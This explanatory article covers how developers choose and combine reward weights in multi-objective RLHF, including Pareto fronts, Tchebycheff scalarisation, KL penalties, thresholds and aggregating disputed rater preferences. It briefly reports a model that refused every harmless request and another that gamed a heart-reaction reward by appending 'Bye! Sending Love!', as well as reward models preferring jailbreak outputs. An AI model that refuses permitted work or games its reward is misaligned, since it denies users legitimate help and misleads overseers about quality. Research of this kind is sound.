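# Choosing reward weights when the reference judgements are incomplete or disputed

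## What reward weights are, and how the judgements behind them fall short

Reward weights are the numbers that fix how much each of several goals counts when developers train a machine-learning system to pursue them together. A chat assistant, for instance, may have to be correct, harmless and brief. Developers build a numerical score for each of these qualities, called a reward term, and then combine the scores, because the usual training methods can raise only one number at a time. The commonest combination is a weighted sum:

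R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the reward terms for one output, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and R is the total reward. Any rule that turns several terms into one number is called a scalarisation, and the weighted sum is the simplest. The weights act as exchange rates between terms. If correctness has a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, one point of correctness is worth two points of brevity.

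The rate depends on the units. If one term runs from 0 to 100 across typical outputs and another from 0 to 1, equal weights give the first nearly all the influence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a teaching text, therefore recommends that developers normalise each term separately before applying the weights.

Developers usually use reference judgements to choose the weights or to check them afterwards: ratings, comparisons, labels or user feedback. Often these judgements cover only part of what matters (a partial reference), or competent people disagree about them for reasons other than error (a disputed reference).

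### From judgements to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a system called a policy produces outputs and learns from the reward they earn. For each input, the policy gives every possible output a probability, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. A program can compute the reward for a sum or a piece of code. Most other qualities need human judges, whose ratings are expensive, slow to collect and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes. Developers therefore gather a limited number of judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model can score far more outputs than people could read.

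The judgements are often comparisons between two outputs. To turn comparisons into scores, developers generally rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring output A to output B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

When two options have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. If the rewards differ by 1, the chance of choosing the higher-reward option is 73%, and if they differ by 3, it is 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other. The model is built on the assumption that a single reward lies behind all the choices, so any disagreement between raters counts as chance. The 2017 paper also allowed for raters who make mistakes at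 a constant rate, however obvious the better option is.

A reward model is trustworthy only for outputs that resemble those it learned from. For this reason developers subtract a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and train the policy to maximise

average R − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, explain that the cost grows without limit for outputs that the starting policy treats as impossible. This keeps training away from degenerate text that happens to score well. The penalty also gives the absolute size of the weights a meaning. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of outputs as it was, yet it has the same effect on the trained policy as halving β.

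### Four ways of choosing weights

Developers can pick the weights by hand. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests starting with 2.0 for safety, 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for format, on the grounds that harmful content is a much worse failure than a mediocre answer. That reason supports the order of the weights, but not the choice to count safety twice as much as helpfulness rather than five times as much. In practice, developers try several settings and inspect the results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) held helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, then added a term that predicts whether a user will react with a heart emoji. They trained three versions of a chat model, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on that term, and judged that 0.1 struck the better balance between helpfulness and user reactions.

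A more systematic approach is to fit the weights by regression on human labels. If R is a weighted sum, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes a logistic regression. The inputs are the differences between two outputs on each term, the label is the rater's choice, and the fitted coefficients are the weights. *VisionReward* (2024) applies this to images and videos, with a list of yes-or-no questions as the terms. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) first rescales every term to the same average and spread, then interprets each coefficient as the importance of that quality to human judges. But a coefficient only describes what influenced these raters on these pairs, and when two qualities rise and fall together, the coefficients cannot show which one the raters cared about.

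The labels don't have to come from raters. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI wrote down how a model should handle unsafe requests and generated four answers of known quality to each prompt. They fitted weights for about twenty features, such as whether a refusal includes an apology or criticises the user. They added the weighted features to an existing reward model's score, and the fitting penalised every pair in which the better answer didn't score at least one point more than the worse one. Because there were so few weights to fit, about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

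Fitted weights can also vary from case to case. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes reward models in which a small additional network, called a gating network, sets the weights. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every comparison has its own ideal weight vector, with weights near zero for irrelevant qualities. If so, any fixed set of weights is an average over cases that need different weights.

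Developers can search for the weights that score best on a validation set (data held back from training) instead of explaining individual choices. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, chose 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence because this mixture best separated good answers from bad ones on the prompts of RewardBench, a public test for reward models. Such a search takes little computation when the scores already exist. It takes much more when every trial means training a policy, as in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (2019), which uses Bayesian optimisation. In this method, a statistical model proposes reward settings, a policy trains on them for a fixed number of steps, and its validation score guides the next proposal. By the formula in *EMORL* (2025), a full grid in steps of 0.1 needs on the order of a thousand trials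 for three reward terms and a million for six, though a search that discards unpromising regions early needs far fewer.

The remaining option is to adjust the weights during training. Some terms are easier to learn than others, and with fixed weights, training keeps putting effort into terms the policy has already mastered. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests two remedies on models trained on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The first keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the total reward by a factor that grows when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front, the set of results that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. The second needs no stated preferences. It uses the gradients (the directions in which training would change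 the model) to estimate how much each objective contributes to overall improvement, and shifts weight accordingly. Both methods identify where further training would help, but developers still need the reference judgements to determine how much clarity a reader would give up for a shorter answer.

### Four defects of a reference

Reference judgements may leave out cases, qualities or delayed effects. Mu and colleagues' human comparison data contained too few cases of raters marking down refusals of harmless requests. The first model they trained on these data refused every harmless request in the evaluation set and achieved a perfect safety score, so they had to repair the data. A missing quality is harder to notice, because ratings that don't cover brevity, for example, give no sign that anyone wanted it. A rater who grades medical advice immediately also misses delayed effects, such as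 whether the patient recovered.

Raters also make factual errors. When some of OpenAI's annotators ranked responses to requests about self-harm, they favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Clearer instructions or a second check can correct such mistakes. Adding raters helps only if their mistakes are independent, and raters who all assume the user is in the US will repeat this one.

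A proxy can mislead even when every label is accurate, because it records something other than what the developers want. At Meta, for example, Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as a proxy because they correlated with users returning to the service. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often to close a conversation warmly, and when training optimized too hard for hearts, the model began to end its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!". To prevent this, the developers needed a better measure or a lower weight on this one, not cleaner labels.

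Finally, raters who know the same facts may disagree without any of them being wrong, because they differ in what they value or in how much risk they will accept. Collecting more labels will then give a more exact measure of the disagreement but won't resolve it, so somebody has to decide how the opposing views should count.

It is often hard to tell whether judgements are incomplete or disputed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed some 61,000 physician judgements of whether an AI system's answer met a written criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases overall. They split on 28.0% of cases where the user's question lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% where medicine itself had no settled answer, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Some apparent disputes may therefore be incomplete cases, which extra context could resolve.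 But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most cases (94%) had just two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so the data don't show whether a split reflects a lasting difference of opinion or a momentary lapse.

The HelpSteer2 dataset has all four defects. It consists of about 21,000 answers that paid annotators in the United States rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

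- It is incomplete, because Wang, Dong and colleagues removed prompts in other languages and prompts with computer code, which their annotators were not equipped to judge.
- It contained errors. The team clarified its guidelines, dropped annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest, and in the end excluded about half of all annotations.
- The ratings are a proxy, since most of the prompts came from ChatGPT users and the annotators could only estimate how useful an answer would have been to the person who asked.
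- The raters also differed without error. The team acknowledged that gaps between ratings can reflect individual preference, yet it discarded answers whose helpfulness ratings lay more than two points apart.

The last step shows how treating one defect can hide another. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 during the project, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of that rise reflects better work by the annotators, but part must come from the selection of ratings, because the team collected up to five per answer and kept the three that agreed most.

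Agreement also varies between qualities. *Poolwise* (2026) compares individual HelpSteer2 annotators with their colleagues and estimates the reliability of one person's rating at 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for coherence. Nearly all the answers were coherent, so there was little real variation for raters to agree on. Ratings for helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, which means a developer could move a lot of weight from one to the other and hardly change the ranking, so the weights 0.65 and 0.8 look more precise than the data justify.

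### A health-advice assistant

An invented example shows the fourth defect on its own. Suppose developers score a health assistant's answers from 0 to 1 on accuracy, caution and brevity. A user asks about a headache that has lasted three days. Answer A names the most likely cause and a remedy in four lines. Answer B gives much the same advice, adds a list of warning signs and recommends an appointment. Ten clinicians accept the scores below but disagree about how much caution is right. Six have seen serious illness missed and would weight accuracy at 0.5, caution at 0.4 and brevity at 0.1. The other four worry about needless appointments and about patients who stop reading, and prefer weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

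| | Accuracy | Caution | Brevity | Total with the weights of the six | Total with the weights of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Answer B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The ranking reverses even though both groups agree on every score and on the weight of accuracy. With accuracy's weight fixed at 0.5, the two answers tie when caution has a weight of 0.3, and a caution weight above or below 0.3 is defensible.

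If all ten clinicians choose an answer and the developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to their choices, answer B's reward is higher by ln(6/4), or about 0.41. Ten clinicians who each had only a 60% chance of choosing B would, on average, produce the same figure, so the fitted reward does not show whether the panel was divided or hesitant.

Four kinds of evidence can help developers decide what to do in this position. Proofs show what follows from stated assumptions, such as which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach, but not whether a real panel or model satisfies those assumptions. Studies of raters measure how much people differ and sometimes why, but they do not show what a system learns from the raters' labels. Training experiments can isolate the effect of changing a weight, at least for the models and measures the experimenters chose. Records of deployed systems show how real users behave.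 Meta's live comparison, for example, used at least a million prompts for each version. However, companies decide which outcomes to record and which figures to publish.

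## What a weighted sum of objectives can and cannot express

Even with complete and undisputed judgements, some sensible compromises between reward terms never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights are. Suppose an assistant can give one of three answers, scored from 0 to 1 for thoroughness and brevity. Answer A scores (1, 0), B scores (0.4, 0.4) and C scores (0, 1). B is a compromise between the two terms, but with any positive weights, A or C has a higher weighted sum.

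One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. Nothing dominates any of these three answers, so all are on the Pareto front. A is more thorough but less brief than B, and C is briefer but less thorough than B.

If thoroughness has a weight of w and brevity a weight of 1 − w, A's total is w, C's is 1 − w, and B's is 0.4 for every w. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so B never wins.

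On a graph with one term on each axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last available option. That option always lies on the convex outer edge of the set, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. B sits in a dent between A and C, so the line never touches it last, whatever the weights. Points that the line can touch last are called supported points. *GaussianPSL* (2025), a paper on learning whole Pareto fronts, credits this result to Das and Dennis (1997), among others.

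Developers accept the limit because weighted sums are convenient. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that a weighted sum distributes over addition. The weighted total for a sequence of actions is therefore the sum of the weighted rewards at each step, so standard training methods work without modification.

### The Tchebycheff rule

Tchebycheff scalarisation can select B. It starts from an ideal point z, which combines the best attainable score on each term, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

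maxᵢ λᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ)

Here the ideal point is (1, 1). With weights of 0.5 each, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for both A and C, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for B, so B wins. B still wins if both weights lie between 0.375 and 0.625.

*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) treats the two rules as ends of one family, which measures distance from the ideal point by a p-norm. At p = 1, the distance is the sum of the shortfalls. As p grows, the largest shortfall counts for more, and at p = ∞ only the largest counts. With equal weights, B overtakes A and C once p exceeds about 1.36, so a small departure from the weighted sum is enough to put B first in this case.

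The rule has practical drawbacks. In reinforcement learning, developers rarely know the best attainable score on each term in advance, so *GraphAllocBench* (2026) uses an estimate that changes during training. The maximum also changes abruptly when a different term becomes the worst, which makes the rule awkward to use in gradient-based training. A smoothed version avoids this problem and was the most robust rule *GraphAllocBench* tested on fronts with deep dents.

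Training with the Tchebycheff rule is not guaranteed to find every point on the Pareto front. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested this rule and the weighted sum, with eleven weight settings, in a small environment whose front has concave regions. The weighted sum missed the solutions in those regions, while the Tchebycheff rule found several of them but not the whole front. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps sets of undominated returns instead of a single total, found most of the solutions.

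### Randomising between the extremes

The example assumes that policies can't randomise. An assistant that tosses a coin to choose between A and C scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, which beats B on both terms. B is then no longer on the front of average scores, so the dent disappears.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the attainable average returns form a convex set, and that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the objectives for some non-negative weights. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards, and policies that may randomise but follow the same rule throughout. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set of attainable returns was irregular in shape.

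*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for tasks of fixed length, the set is a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces. It also confirms that the result fails for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, because some points on their front have no weights that select them. The weights must also be strictly positive to guarantee a Pareto-optimal result. If two options score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7), a weight of zero on the second term leaves them tied, although the second option is better.

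Randomisation helps with other rules too. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies tasks judged on long-run average cost, under any rule that always favours an improvement on one objective when the others stay the same. The best policy under such a rule is a mixture of deterministic Pareto-optimal policies, and the mixture needs no more policies than there are objectives.

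These proofs are about averages, but each user receives one answer. Under the coin toss, half the users get A, half get C, and nobody gets the compromise, B. If an answer is only as useful as its weaker quality, A and C are worth 0 and B is worth 0.4. The coin toss is then worth 0 to every user, even though both its average scores are 0.5. Developers who care about individual answers can score each answer by its weaker quality before averaging. This still gives one number per answer, which ordinary training can maximise, and B now scores highest.

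The coin toss is also hard to obtain by setting weights. At w = 0.5, A, C and every mixture of them tie. At w = 0.51, the best policy gives A every time. As Lu and colleagues point out, almost all weights lead to a deterministic policy at a corner of the set, and the few that allow mixtures don't determine which mixture training produces. The Tchebycheff rule gives finer control, as Qiu and colleagues point out with a similar example. If A and C are the only options, weights of 0.7 on thoroughness and 0.3 on brevity lead to a policy that gives A exactly 70% of the time.

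### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty removes the sudden jump. For a single prompt, the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL penalty has a known form:

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × e^(R(y)/β)

*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same form for each update of a policy trained on a weighted sum. Suppose A, B and C start equally likely and β is 0.1. With w = 0.5, the trained policy produces A and C 42% of the time each and B 16%. With w = 0.6, A rises to 79% and the others fall to about 11% each. The policy now shifts gradually as the weights change.

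Changing the weights alone still never makes B, the balanced answer, the most common one. But if the starting policy gave B 90% of the time, the trained policy at w = 0.5 would give it 77% of the time.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, set out conditions under which, with a KL penalty, every weight vector has exactly one best policy and every Pareto-optimal point is optimal for some weight vector. The conditions are that states and actions are finite, the policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, and the penalty is part of each objective. Because of the last condition, the Pareto front is computed from reward minus penalty, so a policy can be on it without being on the front for the rewards alone.

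Lu and colleagues obtained a similar result with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. On four simulated-robot tasks, their method outperformed earlier weighted-sum methods and made training more stable. On one of the tasks, too large a bonus lowered final performance.

A very weak penalty brings back the original problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that as the penalty shrinks, the policy concentrates on the outputs that are best under the training weights. Anyone who prefers different weights and would rank another output first is then worse off than if the output had been chosen after their preferences were known.

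### What a weight of 0.25 means

A weight depends on the units of its term, so "brevity counts for a quarter" is incomplete until someone defines one point of brevity. Adding the same constant to every score on a term, however, does not change the ranking.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) shows how developers can justify a weight by the ranges of the reward terms. The paper trains search agents, which are models that look up documents before answering, with one term for answer accuracy and another for progress in finding the right documents. Both terms range from 0 to 1. With a weight of 0.25 on retrieval progress, that term can separate two attempts whose answers are about equally good, but a fully correct answer always outranks one that scores zero for accuracy.

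The range is only an upper limit on a term's influence. Its influence in training depends on how much the term varies between the outputs that the policy produces. When all attempts at a question have the same accuracy, even a small retrieval bonus decides which attempts the training reinforces. The developers therefore tried several weights on 3,840 saved attempts, in groups of five, and checked how often the bonus reversed the ranking within a group. They did this without looking at evaluation scores.

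Evenly spaced weights also do not give evenly spaced trade-offs. Das and Dennis explained in 1997 that each weight corresponds to a slope of the front, and equal steps in weight can cover very unequal stretches of it. To see this with the KL formula, suppose A and C are the only answers, equally likely at the start, and β is again 0.1.

| Weight on thoroughness | How often the policy gives A |
|---|---|
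| 0 | under 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% |
| 0.445 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.555 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 99.3% |
| 1 | over 99.99% |

The middle half of the range lies between weights of 0.445 and 0.555. A developer who tries only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 therefore sees two extremes and one even split, and may wrongly conclude that nothing lies between them.

Jiang and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far the result moves along the front as the weight changes, then choosing weights whose results are evenly spaced. When they don't know the front's shape, they alternate between training policies and updating their estimate of it. On simple choice problems, simulated control tasks and language models, their method covered the front more evenly than other methods with the same training budget. But they measure distance in units of the reward terms, so rescaling a term also changes which points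 count as evenly spaced.

### Thresholds and priorities

Developers can avoid choosing a weight by stating a required level instead. Let J₁ be a policy's average thoroughness and J₂ its average brevity, and suppose they want the highest J₁ for which J₂ is at least c. The standard method introduces a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

J₁ + λ(J₂ − c)

Since λc is the same for every policy, this amounts to maximising J₁ + λJ₂, a weighted sum in which λ is the weight on brevity. If λ is too small, brevity falls short of c. Suppose that for some λ, the best policy meets the requirement exactly (J₂ = c). Any other policy that meets the requirement has at least as much brevity and no higher weighted sum, so it cannot have a higher J₁. The multiplier is therefore the weight at which the required level is just met. It is also the rate at which thoroughness falls as c increases.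 If the best policy for J₁ alone is already brief enough, the multiplier is zero.

In the example with A and C, an average brevity of at least 0.25 requires a λ of 0.89 when β is 0.1, but a λ of 0.45 when β is 0.5. The weight therefore depends on β, a training setting unrelated to how much anyone values brevity, while the threshold keeps its meaning. Constrained training methods can find λ automatically, but someone still has to choose the threshold c.

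Thresholds can also select answers that weights cannot. If the assistant must choose one answer without randomising, and brevity must be at least 0.3, then B and C qualify and B is more thorough. No λ gives B the highest weighted sum, because B beats A only when λ is above 1.5 and beats C only when λ is below 0.67. *DARC* (2026) gives a general version of this result for choosing the response with the least estimated disagreement from a list, subject to a minimum estimated value. Ties aside, the chosen response is Pareto-optimal, and some weight selects the same response if it is a supported point.

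For some goals, the weights are computed rather than chosen. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims to maximise the lowest average return, and finds the weights for which the highest attainable weighted sum is smallest. With A and C, those weights are 0.5 each, and the method correctly gives 0.5 as the highest possible minimum. But at those weights every mixture of A and C has the same weighted sum, so the weights alone don't produce the even split.

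A strict priority ordering goes further than a threshold by ranking policies on the first objective and using the second only to break exact ties. A large enough weight on the first objective reproduces this ordering for a short list of fixed options, but no finite weight does when policies can randomise. Suppose thoroughness has strict priority over brevity. One policy gives A 40% of the time and C 60%, averaging 0.4 for thoroughness and 0.6 for brevity. Another gives B 599 times in 600 and A once, averaging about 0.401 and 0.399. The second policy ranks higher because it leads by 0.001 on thoroughness, but a weighted sum would rank it higher only if thoroughness counted about 200 times as much as brevity. If the lead shrank to a millionth, thoroughness would have to count about 200,000 times as much.

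Few developers would accept a large loss of brevity to gain a millionth of a point of thoroughness. When people say that safety comes first, they often mean something closer to a threshold, where they want to reach an acceptable level of safety and then improve the other objectives.

### Whether one number is enough

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a scalar reward, meaning a single number, is enough to account for intelligence. They said that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded separate methods for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that some aspects of intelligence need several separate rewards, and that relying on one number makes unsafe behaviour more likely.

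Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study goals that rank policies by their average returns on several objectives. They prove that a scalar Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum. It therefore cannot express strict priorities, the max-min goal or thresholds, apart from degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem on combining the preferences of different people.

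The proof depends on what it means to express a goal. If it only means making a particular policy come out best, a scalar reward can do this for any deterministic policy that follows the same rule throughout. Skalse and Abate also require the reward to rank all other policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. The difference between these two definitions explains how a Lagrange multiplier can find the best policy under a threshold even though no weighted sum reproduces the threshold's full ranking.

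Skalse and Abate's result on risk contradicts Silver and colleagues more directly. A cautious developer might prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second has the higher average. The usual way to represent caution is to apply a curved function to the total earned. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards typically cannot do this, because the reward at each step can't depend on what the system has already earned. Adding a running total to the state would remove this obstacle, but it would also change the problem they analysed.

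How much these limits matter for a chat assistant depends on the goal. When a policy writes one complete answer and then receives its reward, any function of that answer's scores is itself a scalar reward, so developers can use a curve, set thresholds or base the reward on the lowest score. The limits apply to goals about averages over many answers, such as "at least 95% of answers must be safe", and to agents that earn rewards over many steps. For single answers, the stronger argument for keeping the terms separate is that preferences may change after training, and the terms can't be recovered from a single total.

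Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, have a related dispute about adding up the tasks' losses (measures of error). Kurin, De Palma and colleagues found in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) that plain addition, with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, matched or beat more complicated methods. Hu, Xian and colleagues responded in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) with a proof that, when a linear network is too small to fit all the tasks at once, weighted sums generally cannot reach the whole Pareto front and are especially likely to miss balanced solutions. The two findings are compatible, because a method can perform well on benchmarks and still be unable to reach some compromises.

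Later experiments suggest that the gap is sometimes small. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums with a method that can reach dents, using both to reduce bias in a model trained on census data. The two fronts looked similar, though the weighted sums needed more trials to cover theirs. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves the software around language-model agents, notes that the Tchebycheff rule's ability to reach dents matters only if the objectives conflict. In one of its tests, a single version was best on both objectives, so they required no compromise.

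### Covering many weights with a few policies

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small portfolio of policies can be enough to serve users who want different trade-offs, without a separate policy for each set of weights. For a fixed policy, the weighted total changes linearly with the weights, so a policy that is best for one set of weights is nearly best for similar ones.

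Their algorithm, PALM, guarantees that for every weight vector w, the portfolio contains a policy whose total is at least

(1 − ε) × (best attainable total for w) − δ

The developer controls the tolerances ε and δ through two settings, μ and α. With d reward terms, the portfolio has at most d × (2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(d−1) policies. If μ is 0.1 and α is 0.01, ε is at most 0.2 and the limit is about 560 policies for two terms and 232,000 for three. Portfolios this large would be impractical, but the algorithm stays well below these worst-case limits.

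PALM first builds a grid of weights, with finer steps for small weights. On an even grid in steps of 0.1, the nearest point to weights of (0.95, 0.05) may be (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. PALM then trains a policy for one grid point at a time. After each, it uses the results so far to calculate an upper limit on the total attainable at the other points, and skips any point where an existing policy is close to the limit. Finally, it removes policies that the others make redundant.

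Kim and colleagues tested PALM on four tasks, using language models of three to seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for two tasks and combined models during text generation for the other two. The table shows the largest portfolio for each task.

| Task | Reward terms | Grid points | Policies obtained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
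| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

The evaluation measured each portfolio's worst shortfall on weights that the PALM algorithm had not seen. PALM's portfolios generally did better than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights, except for some of the smallest. This comparison favours PALM in one respect, because PALM obtains more policies than it keeps, while the simpler methods keep every policy they obtain. An evenly spaced grid with the same search and pruning generally did worse than PALM, using a similar number of training runs on average. The HelpSteer portfolios lost only a moderate amount of quality when evaluated on all 19 available reward terms instead of the four used to build them.

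One prompt in the safety task asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. With three policies allowed, the evenly spaced method used the two extremes and weights of (0.5, 0.5), which gave almost the same answer as (0, 1). PALM chose weights of about (0.70, 0.30), which gave a distinctly different answer.

The guarantee applies only to weighted sums of the chosen terms, and only to totals that the available training method can reach. A portfolio can therefore satisfy the guarantee even if none of its policies reliably gives answer B. A user who wants B would then have to choose between policies that favour A, C or a mixture of the two.

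## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

When raters want different things, a single reward model merges their preferences by some rule, even if the developers never chose one. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units of utility (a measure of how much an outcome is worth to a person), and the other 40% prefer B by 6. If all of them choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, people in the larger group pick A 88% of the time and people in the smaller group 0.25% of the time. Across the whole population, A wins

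0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.53

of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to these choices scores A higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. But the average utility of A minus that of B is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, so B is better by 1.2 units per person.

The gap arises because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone who prefers B by 6 units already chooses it nearly every time, so raising the preference to 60 units would lower A's share by only a tenth of a percentage point. Changing a weaker preference has a larger effect. If the larger group preferred A by 1 unit instead of 2, its members would pick A only 73% of the time, and B would win 56% of all comparisons.

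The fitted reward can therefore rank two options differently from both a head count and average utility. If A's supporters prefer it by 2 units and B's supporters prefer B by 6, A wins a head count when its supporters exceed 50% of the population. A gets the higher fitted reward above 57% and the higher average utility only above 75%.

### The Borda result

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting a reward model to comparisons from people who disagree ranks any number of answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It also adds a small penalty on large rewards so that there is exactly one solution.

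With more than two answers, the ranking of A and B can depend on a third. If we add an answer C that everyone likes 3 units less than B, B beats C in 95% of comparisons, but A beats C in only 61%, because the smaller group prefers C to A. The average win rate against the other two answers is now 71% for B and 57% for A, so the fitted reward favours B, even though everyone's preferences between A and B are unchanged.

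The ranking also depends on how often C appears in the data. If developers draw both answers in each pair independently, with A and B equally common, A ranks first as long as C makes up less than about 8% of the draws. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using rewards they estimated for groups of respondents. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. The effect remains even with unlimited comparisons.

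If people always choose the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in people's rankings of all the answers. Very strong likes and dislikes therefore count for less than they would in average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback removes this information, which greatly harms the few users who need it. The researchers also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

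Fitting gives the same ranking as average utility when people differ only by random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. In general, though, no method can recover average utility from anonymous comparisons alone. For example, a 53% share for A could come from the divided population above, where B is better on average, or from one where everyone prefers A by 0.12 units.

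The same merging happens when raters judge by different criteria. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains roughly equal numbers of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. If one reward model is trained on both sets, the mix of labels acts as the weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on this data on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

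Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where the labels conflict. When they ranked answers by the bottom 1% of the range instead of the average, the harmful answer won for 13% of the prompts. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the standard combined model. This cautious ranking is also a choice about how to treat disagreement, because an answer that some raters may strongly dislike loses even if most raters prefer it.

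### Distortion and Nash learning

How much average utility can a training method lose by relying on comparisons? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the worst-case value of this ratio:

best attainable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the policy may deliver only half of what was possible. The analysis assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in their utilities multiplied by a number s that is the same for everyone. The larger s is, the more reliably people pick the answer they prefer.

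The paper compares standard preference training with Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024. Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy. It doesn't give each answer a single reward score. If there is no limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, Nash learning is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries. The table gives the bounds for unlimited data and large s.

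| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference training | At least about s, at most about s²/4 | Grows at least exponentially with s, and can be unbounded if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |

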